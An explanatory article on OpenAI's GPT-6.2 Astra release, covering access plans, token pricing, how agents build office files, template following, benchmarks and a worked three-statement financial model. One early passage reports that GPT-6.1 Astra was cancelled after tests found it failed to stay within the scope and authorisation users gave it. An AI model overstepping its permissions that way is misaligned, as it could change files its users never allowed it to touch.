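# GPT-6.2 Astra for professional documents, financial models and legal work

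## What OpenAI released in November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra is a large language model, a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to read instructions and write answers. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 17 November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI called Astra its "new frontier model for your hardest projects" in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The AI industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable current models.

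Most of OpenAI's claims for the model concern finished work that an employee might send to a client. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reported that OpenAI had trained it to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting more closely, and to match a slide template from an original file or a screenshot. OpenAI also announced record scores on tests of multistep professional work, legal assignments and science, at a fraction of the cost of older or rival models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company believes Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. That claim is much harder to check than whether a slide deck's fonts match its template, because people would first have to agree on a test.

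### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, the first model with the Astra name. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* described its selling point as working directly inside software instead of telling a person what to do next.

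OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled it after internal tests found that the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation, which means doing only what the user has asked for and allowed. Riley dates the decision to the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) is dated 29 September, so the announcement came on 28 September. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol launched at the conference without GPT-6.1 Astra. A law firm or finance department would take GPT-6.1 Astra's fault seriously, since a model that makes office files often has permission to change them.

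The cancelled release also affects how to read the published comparisons. Rojas (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first upgrade to GPT-6 Astra. The improvements OpenAI reports over the previous Astra are therefore relative to the September model. For Sol, the previous model is GPT-6.1 Sol. A score for GPT-6 Astra does not measure GPT-6.2 Astra.

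### Who could use it

ChatGPT now includes Chat, for quick conversation, and Work, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes as an agent for longer tasks that end in a finished deliverable. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as files, a browser or a search index. Codex is OpenAI's separate product for software development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in Work, in Codex and in the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Chat kept its existing models, so answers in the ordinary chat window that week did not come from GPT-6.2 Astra.

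The announcement named subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compared it with OpenAI's help pages plan by plan and found a more complicated picture:

- Plus and Pro subscribers can pick either new model in Work or Codex.
- Business customers, whom the announcement left out, can do so too, depending on their seat and their workspace's permissions.
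- Enterprise and Edu workspaces have both models off by default, until an owner enables them for everyone or for selected roles.
- Neither the announcement nor the release notes name the Free and Go plans.

Having Work does not guarantee access to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* offers the desktop version of Work on every plan. The default setting for Enterprise matters more, because many large law firms and banks buy that plan, and their staff had to wait for an administrator to turn on access. OpenAI's help pages also call the release a "preview" but, as Digital Matters notes, the company does not define the term. New Work chats that use Astra or Sol through the Default setting switch to the new version automatically, so some users changed models without choosing to.

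### How a language model makes an office file

GPT-6.2 Astra accepts text and images but returns only text. A Word document or PowerPoint deck is a compressed bundle of smaller files that record every paragraph, font, cell and position on the page. The model can't return one directly, so it has to write code that builds the file.

Agents of this kind generally follow the same steps. The model first reads the user's instructions and the source files, which software has converted into text or page images. It then writes a short program, often in Python, that uses an existing library to lay out slides or put formulas into cells. If the file already exists, the model writes a set of edits instead. A separate computer runs the program and saves the result. The agent may then turn the file into page images, check them for text that runs off a slide or a table that splits badly, correct the program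 and run it again. It stops when the model judges the file good enough or when it reaches its limit on time or text.

Looking at page images is a good way to catch layout errors but not errors of substance. An image of a spreadsheet shows the numbers in the cells, but not whether the model used a formula for a total or typed it in. A typed total won't update when someone changes an assumption.

OpenAI documents parts of this procedure in *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*. Users can start from instructions, source material, an existing file, a master deck or a reusable template. Work can produce native Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, and in the desktop app it supports Microsoft Excel through an add-in. The desktop app did not offer the same support for PowerPoint at launch, but *Creating slides and docs*, OpenAI's walkthrough for turning a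 meeting transcript into a document and then a deck, offers Word and PowerPoint as alternatives to Google's programs. One of the clearer accounts of the underlying tools comes from a customer, the Californian university Chico State. Its guide for staff and students, *ChatGPT Work*, lists an environment for running code, a browser, files that persist between sessions, specialised "Skills", and sub-agents that can take on parts of a complex task.

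OpenAI documents the checking step less thoroughly. Its *功能* ("Features"), a catalogue of ChatGPT's capabilities, lists a tool to "Read, create, and verify PDF files", but its entries for documents, spreadsheets and presentations mention only creating and editing. The walkthrough advises users to state what should be checked before delivery. Neither is a promise that the model renders and inspects every file it delivers. In its customer training material, OpenAI leaves the final check to people, saying that the team should review sources, assumptions and calculations before anyone acts on the result.

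The model can also produce a finished file by operating the office program on screen, clicking and typing as a person would. This is useful when a program has no interface for other software. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described GPT-6 Astra working this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications. In a demonstration at the GPT-6 Astra launch, it formatted a legal contract.

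### Prices and limits

Developers pay for the API by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Four tokens typically make about three English words. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the newer models come from Newsroom America.

| List price per million tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
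|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Output | $40.00 | $50.00 | $10.00 |

Cached input is text that OpenAI has kept in processed form after a recent request. A language model retains nothing between requests, so an agent that consults a bundle of contracts at each of fifty steps sends the whole bundle fifty times. If the bundle runs to 100,000 tokens, that makes five million input tokens, which cost $40 at the ordinary price. With caching, processing the bundle the first time costs about $1 (storing text for half an hour costs $10 per million tokens), and the other forty-nine times cost about $1.96 in total. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, where storage costs $12.50 per million tokens, the same job costs about $6.15. The input cost of long jobs like this has therefore fallen by about half, compared with the headline cut of 20%. Willison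 (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, called the new cached price great news for long-running agents.

TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's model page, reports that a request with over 272,000 input tokens is charged double the normal rate for all its input and one and a half times the normal rate for all its output. The model can handle 1,050,000 tokens in one request, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 output. That is very roughly 690,000 words in and 96,000 words out, though the output allowance also has to cover the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same three limits for the older model, but the date at which the model's built-in knowledge ends has moved from 30 April to 18 May 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore use a court ruling or a set of accounts from June only if the user supplies it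 or the agent looks it up.

Token prices alone don't determine what a given job will cost, because developers can also set how much effort the model spends on reasoning. Willison, a programmer who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, paid 11.55 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's drawings cost 18.37 and 63.21 cents at the same settings. The newer model was cheaper at high effort but more expensive at maximum, even though its token prices are lower. This is only one prompt, but it shows why comparisons between models usually give a cost per task, which is the average cost of the tokens used for one task in a test.

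OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Price cuts can't explain the whole difference, because even cached input, which had the largest cut, still costs 40% of what it did. The model must also have used fewer tokens or drawn a larger share of them from the cache. Using fewer tokens would fit OpenAI's claim that both new models need less output for demanding tasks. That also matters to ChatGPT subscribers, who pay a flat fee and work within usage limits.

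### Four kinds of evidence

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Answers to arithmetic problems can be marked right or wrong, but a person or another model has to grade a legal memo or a budget against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the memo cites the right clause or mentions that a deadline has passed. The score depends heavily on how the benchmark combines these criteria. A memo that meets nineteen of twenty scores 95% if the benchmark reports the average share of criteria met. The same memo fails if the benchmark reports a pass rate, the share of tasks that meet its full standard, and that standard requires all twenty.

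The developer is the largest source of such scores at any launch. OpenAI has the fullest access to its own model and can run tests that nobody else could afford. Its figures are good evidence of what the model can do under the settings OpenAI chose, but OpenAI also chose which tests and rival models to include in the announcement. Its launch figures put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's competing model, on Agents' Last Exam. Willison wrote on the same day that Astra was scoring slightly below Fable on various other benchmarks, which is compatible with OpenAI's result.

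Customers' statements are based on real work with real deadlines, unlike most tests. Basis, a start-up that makes AI for accountants, tried the model early and reported that it saved a lot of time. But firms like Basis sell products that run on these models, and model developers have little reason to publicise disappointed customers. The time saved also doesn't show whether the accounts were right.

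Outside benchmarks are the best basis for comparing models, because every model faces the same tasks and the rules are usually public. Who wrote a test and who ran it are separate questions, and both matter. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built the legal benchmark in OpenAI's announcement. It is also a customer, and its head of applied research praised the model in the same announcement. Even a test with no such ties covers only the tasks its writers thought of, so a firm cannot learn from it how the model will handle the firm's own template or badly scanned leases.

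Users find problems that no one thought to test for. Theo Browne, who tried GPT-6.2 Astra before release and whose feedback Willison quotes, gave it a long programming task and found it stalled after two hours, waiting for an answer about the name of one of its own working files. Such reports show that a failure happens but not how often, because people who write about a new model are not a random sample of its users, and many of them leave out the settings they used.

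## Slides, documents and spreadsheets that follow a template

OpenAI's claims about office files cover professional conventions and slide templates. Riley reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can match a template's layout, colours and typography "down to the exact font size", whether it has the original file or only a screenshot. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ describes the feature similarly in *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 с возможностью оформить презентацию по скриншоту* (2026) ("OpenAI releases GPT-6.2, which can style a presentation from a screenshot"). Neither report extends the screenshot claim to Word documents or workbooks.

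A user can attach a firm's template, but the model must have learned the conventions that a whole profession shares in training, unless the user spells them out. Often nobody at the firm has written these conventions down. For example, lawyers capitalise the terms that a contract defines, accountants put negative numbers in brackets, and bankers often colour typed-in figures blue and formulas black. A template can also conflict with a convention. If a firm's template shows losses in red with a minus sign, the firm presumably wants that format, even if other accountants use brackets.

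OpenAI counts wording among the conventions the model should follow. *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* ("GPT-6.2 Astra is finally live, from PowerPoint to engines"), an 18 November article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that OpenAI promised fewer empty summaries and more direct, specific sentences, closer to how people write in finance, law and consulting. Some early testers disputed that the writing had improved.

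OpenAI had made part of the claim before. In September it called GPT-6 Astra "our best model for adhering to existing templates" and praised its well laid-out slides. A week later it told business customers that GPT-6 Astra was better at following a company's voice, templates and design standards, so that the first result was closer to something a team could use. OpenAI didn't mention screenshots, exact font sizes or the conventions of particular professions in either statement, so those parts of the claim are new.

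### What the original file contains

A PowerPoint file stores its design separately from its content. The theme lists the colours and fonts. The slide master sets defaults for the whole deck, such as the logo and the position and size of titles. The master has layouts, each a named pattern for one kind of slide, with placeholders (reserved boxes) for a title, text or a picture. A slide records which layout it uses and any settings that differ from it. If the slide gives no size for its title, PowerPoint uses the layout's size, and if the layout gives none, the master's. Changing the master's titles from 30 to 28 points therefore changes every title in the deck, except where a layout or slide sets its own size.

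An agent that has the file can reuse all this without measuring anything. It chooses a layout by name and puts text into the placeholders, which set the font, size, colour and position.

An agent can still make mistakes when it has a template to follow. Tessl hosts instructions for agents that use one company's house template. The code looks up each layout by name and stops with an error if the name doesn't exist, so the agent can't quietly use another layout. The instructions also rule out the simplest way of filling in a subtitle, because it clears the formatting that the box inherits and would produce the wrong font even if the agent had picked the right template and layout.

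The results also depend on the template. *Keep your presentation on-brand with Copilot* explains that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, takes text density and object arrangement from the template's sample slides. If there are too few samples, it uses the slide master instead, and the results may be worse. GPT-6.2 Astra is a different system, but a template of empty layouts doesn't show it how much text the firm accepts on a slide either.

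### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot contains only pixels. The agent can read a flat colour more or less directly from the image, but font size is harder to determine.

PowerPoint's standard widescreen slide is 7.5 inches (540 points) high, so each point takes up two pixels in a screenshot 1,080 pixels high. The model can't measure a font's nominal size directly, because that includes space above and below the letters. It can estimate the height of the capitals, but it has to identify the font to convert that height into a nominal size. Capitals are about 72% of the nominal size in Arial and about 63% in Calibri, so capitals 34 pixels high would mean a title of about 24 points in Arial or 27 points in Calibri.

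It also needs the page size. The standard widescreen page in Google Slides is 5.625 inches high, where the title in the same picture is 18 points. Even a correct measurement can differ from the template's font size, because PowerPoint sometimes shrinks text to fit its box. A title set at 38 points in the master may appear at 34.2 points in the screenshot.

OpenAI's claim is still plausible, because most font sizes are whole numbers, a sharp picture of a common font leaves few possible sizes, and an agent can render its own slide and compare it with the original. But an agent with only a screenshot has to estimate the font size, which it could copy if it had the file.

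| Part of the design | Original file | Screenshot | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Usually a native chart with its data | Bars, lines and labels | Exact values, or the ability to edit the chart |
| Layouts | Every layout the firm has made | The one slide in the picture | Designs for all other kinds of slide |
| Master | Defaults that all slides share | Nothing | The ability to change the whole deck at once |
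| Fonts | Names | Letter shapes | The firm's own font, if the model picks a lookalike |
| Colours | A named palette | Individual shades | Shapes that change colour with the palette |

The loss of the slide master is the easiest to overlook, because the deck can look identical to the firm's own if the agent places ordinary text boxes and a picture of the logo in the right spots. But when the firm changes its logo, someone has to replace it on every slide by hand.

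Fonts can cause trouble even when the agent has the file, because the computer that builds the slides may not have the firm's font or may break lines differently. *Hands On Deck*, a set of instructions for slide-building agents from the AI media company Every, notes that serif fonts wrap differently in PowerPoint than in the browser that lays out the slide, and that a clipped last line can't be seen at thumbnail size. It therefore tells the agent to zoom in on the exact box before dismissing a warning about overflowing text.

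Agents also use screenshots to check finished work, and they can miss mistakes that a screenshot doesn't show. Deckary's *GPT-6 Astra Computer Use*, a blog post from a company that sells an AI tool for PowerPoint, points out that a picture of a slide doesn't show whether the chart uses the right source, whether every object is still editable, or whether a slide that was off screen kept its layout.

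In documents and spreadsheets, too, what a reader sees can differ from what the file contains. The number on clause 3.2 of a contract may be automatic or typed. If the model typed it, a lawyer who inserts a new clause above it has to renumber the rest and correct every cross-reference. A new workbook can look identical to the firm's template but lack its formulas and drop-down lists.

### Checking a ten-slide board deck

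Suppose a company secretary asks the model for a board deck. The secretary attaches the house template, the quarter's accounts and the agenda, and gives five instructions:

1. Make exactly ten slides, in the order of the agenda.
2. Use only the template's own layouts.
3. Write each title as a full sentence of no more than two lines.
4. Make every chart editable and put its source underneath.
5. Copy the legal notice onto slide ten word for word.

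A reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these, but getting all five right is hard. If the model followed each instruction 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all five in about 59% of decks. Real failures tend to cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide. The third and fourth instructions also apply to many slides, so a single three-line title breaks the third.

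To check the formatting, the reviewer would open the file in PowerPoint and:

- use the Reset command on each slide, which returns placeholders to the layout's settings. If the text jumps, the model has overridden the template;
- right-click each chart and choose Edit Data, which won't work if the chart is a picture;
- open the Replace Fonts list and look for fonts that aren't the firm's;
- view every slide at full size, looking for clipped lines and overlapping objects;
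- compare the legal notice with the original by software, since a person can easily miss one changed word.

The deck could pass all of these checks and still give March's cash balance as June's. The reviewer also has to trace each figure to the accounts, including its unit and period, and check that each title agrees with the chart below it. The hardest errors to spot are omissions, such as a broken loan condition that appears in the notes to the accounts but not on any of the ten slides. Anyone who knows PowerPoint can check the formatting in a few minutes, but checking the content takes longer and requires someone who understands the company.

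OpenAI's walkthrough for slides and documents sensibly separates writing the content from making the slides. The user first asks ChatGPT for a plain document, describing its structure or attaching an example, and tells it to flag missing details. The user then checks the document against the original source and, once it is approved, uses it as the basis for the deck. If a number on a slide is wrong, the reviewer can tell whether the error was introduced in the document or in the slides.

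### Demonstrations and tests

OpenAI supported its template claim with examples rather than a score. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks from the launch announcement's charts. They cover professional, legal and scientific work, programming, computer-aided design, automation and general ability, but none tests whether a model follows a template or a user's directions inside a file. The closest is an internal benchmark that Mowshowitz writes as "DGPval v2", presumably a new version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of work products from many occupations. In the original GDPval, experts compared the model's files with those of human professionals. Formatting could affect which file they preferred, but a preference for the whole file doesn't show whether the model used the right layout.

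钛媒体 reports that OpenAI asked both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to update a retailer's first-quarter results deck using its second-quarter results announcement and regulatory filings. Both models found the main reasons for the growth in profit. GPT-6.2 Astra also put the 5.3% rise in sales into a title and separated online sales from shop sales. It advised the retailer to keep popular products in stock and not to budget for another tariff refund like the one it had received.

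Updating an old deck tests template following well because the model has finished slides to copy from, but the improvements that 钛媒体 reports here are all in the content. The advice about the refund is sound, since a one-off gain can make a quarter look better than the underlying business. If the user had asked only for an update, though, a strict reviewer might count the recommendations as a departure from the instructions. OpenAI also chose the example, and one pair of decks isn't enough to tell how often the newer model does better.

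Both of OpenAI's spreadsheet examples were financial. According to Коммерсантъ, one was an editable Excel revenue forecast that the model built from financial statements. Users need a forecast they can edit, but an editable forecast can still have wrong formulas.

ClickUp, an OpenAI partner that makes software for office work, compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the models already in its product, using judges who did not know which model had made what. 钛媒体 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used about 40% fewer tokens to make apps, dashboards and presentations, and that the work needed about 30% fewer rounds of review and revision. This suggests that first drafts were closer to what people wanted. But the review figure combines presentations with apps and dashboards, and a reviewer may send a deck back for reasons unrelated to its template.

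More detailed slide scores exist for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Model ML, which tests models on investment banking work, had it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol build PowerPoint decks. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.14 for instruction following, against the older model's 61.93, and 76.83 for visual quality, against a range of 67.25 to 72.25. Both models completed 95% of their decks. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 289.8 seconds, about two-thirds of the older model's.

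Instruction following was the lowest of the quality scores for both models. Model ML also found GPT-6 Astra's clearest advantage in open-ended design, where the prompt prescribes less and the model decides the composition. A board deck with a house template and five instructions leaves the model much less to decide. These results support OpenAI's September claim that GPT-6 Astra was an advance in making slides, but they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on it.

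Early hands-on accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra mostly concern other kinds of work. In *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, Caswell (2026) asked for a website to organise family life and got one worth using in about 15 minutes. The model was free to choose the design, so the result is weak evidence of whether it can follow someone else's. 钛媒体 collected other testers' complaints about programming and long tasks but did not test any slides itself.

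The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, using tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard covers the whole job, so a model could format its files perfectly and still fall short.

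## Financial models and accounting

A financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts from a few assumptions, such as how fast its sales will grow. Banks use these spreadsheets to value companies, lenders use them to judge whether a borrower can repay, and companies use them to plan their spending. A spreadsheet can follow every convention of the profession and still contain wrong numbers, or numbers that become wrong when someone changes an assumption.

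### A small financial model

Most financial models forecast three linked statements. The income statement records the year's sales and costs and ends with the profit, or net income. The cash flow statement records money coming in and going out. Cash flow differs from profit because customers pay late, and because a company pays for a machine at once but spreads the cost over the years it uses the machine. The balance sheet lists what the company owns on the last day of the year and who has a claim on it. Lenders' claims are debt, and the rest is the owners' equity, so debt and equity must add up to the value of what the company owns.

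Take a company whose revenue last year was 100 (in millions of pounds, say). It starts this year with 20 in cash, 80 in fixed assets such as machinery, and 20 in receivables, which are bills its customers haven't paid yet. Against that total of 120 it has 50 of debt and 70 of equity. The forecast assumes that:

- revenue grows by 10%;
- operating costs are 60% of revenue;
- depreciation, the year's share of the cost of the machinery, is 10;
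- interest is 4, and tax is 25% of profit before tax;
- the company spends 15 on new machinery;
- receivables stay at 20% of revenue;
- the company pays no dividends and neither borrows nor repays any debt.

Revenue is 110 and operating costs are 66. Subtracting depreciation and interest leaves a profit before tax of 30. Tax is 7.5, so net income is 22.5.

The cash flow statement starts from net income of 22.5. It adds back the 10 of depreciation, because no money leaves the company when a machine loses value. It subtracts 2 because receivables rose from 20 to 22, so the company has counted revenue it hasn't yet received. It also subtracts the 15 spent on new machinery. Cash therefore rises by 15.5, from 20 to 35.5.

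Fixed assets end the year at 85, which is the opening 80 plus 15 of spending minus 10 of depreciation. Cash and receivables bring total assets to 142.5. Debt is still 50 and the year's profit has raised equity from 70 to 92.5, so debt and equity also total 142.5.

### How a balanced workbook can be wrong

If someone typed 7.5 into this workbook's tax cell instead of a formula that takes 25% of profit before tax, the number would be correct at 10% growth, and nobody could spot the problem on a printed page. If a manager then cut growth to 5%, the cell would still show 7.5, which would no longer be correct.

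| | 10% growth | 5% growth, tax as a formula | 5% growth, tax typed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 110 | 105 | 105 |
| Profit before tax | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Tax | 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Net income | 22.5 | 21 | 20.5 |
| Closing cash | 35.5 | 35 | 34.5 |
| Receivables | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Fixed assets | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| **Total assets** | **142.5** | **141** | **140.5** |
| Debt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equity | 92.5 | 91 | 90.5 |
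| **Debt and equity** | **142.5** | **141** | **140.5** |

The faulty version still balances, at 140.5 instead of the correct 141. Tax affects both sides of the balance sheet through net income, so an extra 0.5 of tax lowers both cash and equity by 0.5. The balance check is more useful for catching broken links between the statements. If the builder had forgotten to subtract the rise in receivables from cash, assets in the 5% case would exceed debt plus equity by 1.

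An error of 0.5 grows as the user moves further from the original assumption, and people build financial models in order to change the assumptions. Each percentage point of growth changes the correct tax by 0.1, but the typed figure stays the same, so the workbook would exaggerate the difference in net income between good and bad years. If revenue fell by 10%, the correct tax would be 5.5, and the typed figure would make net income 14.5 instead of 16.5. If revenue grew by 20%, the same figure would overstate net income by 1.

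An AI agent can easily enter a fixed number where a formula belongs, because the program it writes to build the workbook can calculate a tax of 7.5, for example, and put only the result in the cell. A picture of the page won't show the mistake.

A reviewer with the actual file has several ways to find the error:

- Divide tax by profit before tax. In the faulty version the answer is 26.8%, when the stated rate is 25%.
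- Use Excel's Go To Special command to select all the typed numbers, and look for any among the calculations.
- Set growth to zero and see what moves. Revenue should return to 100 and tax should fall to 6.5.

These tests find bad formulas but not bad inputs or assumptions. The reviewer still has to trace each input to the company's accounts, as with the board deck, and ask why costs should stay at 60% of revenue.

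### Basis and the time that accounting takes

According to Riley, the accounting start-up Basis said that with GPT-6.2 Astra its average time for "long-horizon" (many-step) accounting work fell by 50%, and the time for its most complex work fell by up to 73%.

It is unclear what Basis timed in November. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, a customer story from 28 September, describes an earlier test in which Basis gave a complicated 50-tab tax workbook to both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra finished in half the time, but the test timed only the AI, not the accountants. If Basis used the same method in November, its 50% is also a cut in the agent's running time.

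The baseline matters even more, and the figures Riley reports are consistent with either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a job takes GPT-5.6 Sol four hours and GPT-6 Astra two, as in the September test. If Basis compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra takes one hour. If it used GPT-5.6 Sol again, GPT-6.2 Astra takes two hours and is no faster than GPT-6 Astra.

They also don't show whether the time included checking. Suppose the agent works for two hours and an accountant then spends three hours reviewing the result. Halving the agent's time shortens the whole job from five hours to four, a saving of 20%. The extra hour would help a firm near a filing deadline, but the accountant still spends three hours on the review. The firm's staff costs fall only if the new model's work is also quicker to review, which is possible but can't be determined from a running time.

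OpenAI reports that Basis's internal evaluation scores rose by about 20% with GPT-6 Astra, because the model better understood when to ask questions, flag assumptions and follow instructions. Reviewers don't have to hunt for assumptions that the model has flagged. But the size of the gain is hard to judge without the actual scores. A 20% rise from a score of 60, for example, could mean 72, or 80 if Basis meant percentage points.

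Basis evaluates its agents' final answers and how they work, including whether they follow templates, consult primary sources on tax questions and check their own work. This is a sensible way to test accounting agents, since an agent that gets a correct answer from an unreliable website may get a wrong one next time. Basis also found that GPT-6 Astra made better decisions at the start of a job and spent less time correcting mistakes. At least for that model, some of the extra speed seems to have come from working better rather than from skipping checks.

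In August 2025, Basis's agents already ran on four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and OpenAI (2025) reported that they helped accounting firms save up to 30% of their time. This is another best case from a customer story, but it measures the firms' own time, which they pay for. An equivalent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra would be more useful to a firm than the agent's running time.

### Hebbia's tests of financial research

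Hebbia makes AI tools that bankers and investors use to search and analyse large sets of documents. It tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in September. OpenAI's *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra* gives the figures from that testing, but it appeared on 20 November, three days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers could easily mistake them for the newer model's.

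The tests followed the work from source documents to finished presentations and compared GPT-6 Astra with other models. Hebbia measured three things:

- **Presentation requirements.** GPT-6 Astra met 97.9% of those that applied, a lead of 14.4 percentage points. The best alternative must therefore have met about 83.5%.
- **Citation relevance.** Of the excerpts that GPT-6 Astra cited, 99.5% were relevant to the question.
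- **Source coverage.** GPT-6 Astra led the best alternative by 13.6 points in citing the types of source that the task required.

Relevance and coverage are useful together because a model could score 100% for relevance by citing one good passage and ignoring everything else. For example, a question about whether a company can afford more debt may require the annual report, the loan agreement and the latest investor call, and a model that read only the annual report would score lower on coverage.

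Neither measure shows that the answer is right. An agent could cite the exact clause that limits a company's borrowing but test the limit against last year's profit. The citation would count as relevant and would show a reviewer where to check, but the conclusion could still be wrong.

The presentation score is the average share of criteria met, not a pass rate. If each presentation had twenty requirements and failures were independent, about 65% of GPT-6 Astra's presentations would meet all twenty, compared with about 3% for the best alternative. These are rough estimates, but a 14.4-point lead near the top of the scale could mean far fewer corrections.

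GPT-6 Astra did less well on presentations in AA-Briefcase, a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis. The test gives models projects that would take people weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on rubric scores and quality of analysis but was rated lower for presentation quality, where GPT-5.6 Sol led every model. A presentation can meet a client's requirements and still look worse than a rival's. However, the tests disagree about visual quality, since Model ML rated GPT-6 Astra's slides above GPT-5.6 Sol's.

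Hebbia is an OpenAI customer and, in a post about GPT-5, called itself "OpenAI's research partner for financial services agents". It is well placed to design a good test because it has its own benchmark of more than 600 workflows from investment banking, private equity, credit and public equities. It also has a practical reason to find out which model is better, because it isn't tied to one supplier. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Hebbia uses Claude to run each step of an analysis across hundreds of documents. But in its headline figures, OpenAI doesn't name the alternatives that GPT-6 Astra beat.

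### ChatGPT for Financial Services

OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT Work for banks and other financial institutions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (10 September 2026) names the banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore as design partners. The product started with investment banking and equity research, where the partners' biggest problems were getting reliable access to data and producing good files.

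It offers three routes to financial data:

- **Built-in data.** OpenAI stores and indexes datasets from providers such as Daloopa, PitchBook, LSEG News and Crunchbase. They include financial statements, transcripts of earnings calls and information on private companies. Customers don't need a separate contract for them.
- **Existing subscriptions.** OpenAI was working with S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, Dow Jones Factiva and Moody's on a shared sign-in, so that users could reach data their firm already pays for.
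- **Connectors.** More than 50 links to outside services include the document stores Datasite and Box. OpenAI says it tuned some of the most popular, such as those for S&P Global and FactSet, because connectors of this kind can be hard to use well.

Because OpenAI hosts the built-in data, the product can link a figure to the table or passage it came from. OpenAI's example is adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents), and bankers often value a company at a multiple of it. The small company above has revenue of 110 and operating costs of 66, so its EBITDA is 44. If its managers describe 4 of those costs as a one-off and report an adjusted EBITDA of 48, the company's value at eight times EBITDA rises from 352 to 384.

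A link to the right note saves the banker from searching a long filing for the reason behind the adjustment, but the banker still has to decide whether the cost will recur. Good data also doesn't prevent formula errors. An agent could take every input from the right table and then type in the tax as a fixed number instead of calculating it with a formula.

The product also has features that a bank's compliance department would ask for. Administrators can publish Excel, Word and PowerPoint templates, control whether connected apps may change data or only read it, and export activity logs for investigations. They can also set up separate workspaces as information barriers so that, for example, a team advising a bidder can't see the files of a team advising the target. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on a firm's data.

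It's unclear whether the product now runs GPT-6.2 Astra. It launched with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI promised to add newer models as they came out. The product is based on ChatGPT Work, where GPT-6.2 Astra is available. But it uses the access controls of ChatGPT Enterprise, and in Enterprise workspaces the new model is off until an owner enables it. A bank should check which model its staff can select before applying any GPT-6.2 result to their work. OpenAI's launch claims for the product, including that its model is "state of the art" in financial reasoning, are about GPT-6 Astra.

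### Finance benchmarks

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model scored 68.4% on an internal benchmark of the financial modelling that junior investment bankers do in spreadsheets. The result is now useful mainly as history, because OpenAI has since released several generations of models and outsiders can't inspect the test to see what the missing 31.6% would mean for a bank.

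Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, offers a more open comparison in *Finance Agent v2*, a set of 927 expert-reviewed questions that represent the work of entry-level financial analysts. The company keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. As of June 2026, no model scored above 58% with partial credit, and all scored below 46% when answers had to be perfect. Models could handle simple retrieval but struggled with longer tasks that needed precise numbers and knowledge of industry conventions. Financial modelling was one of the two hardest of the nine categories, with a best score of 23%.

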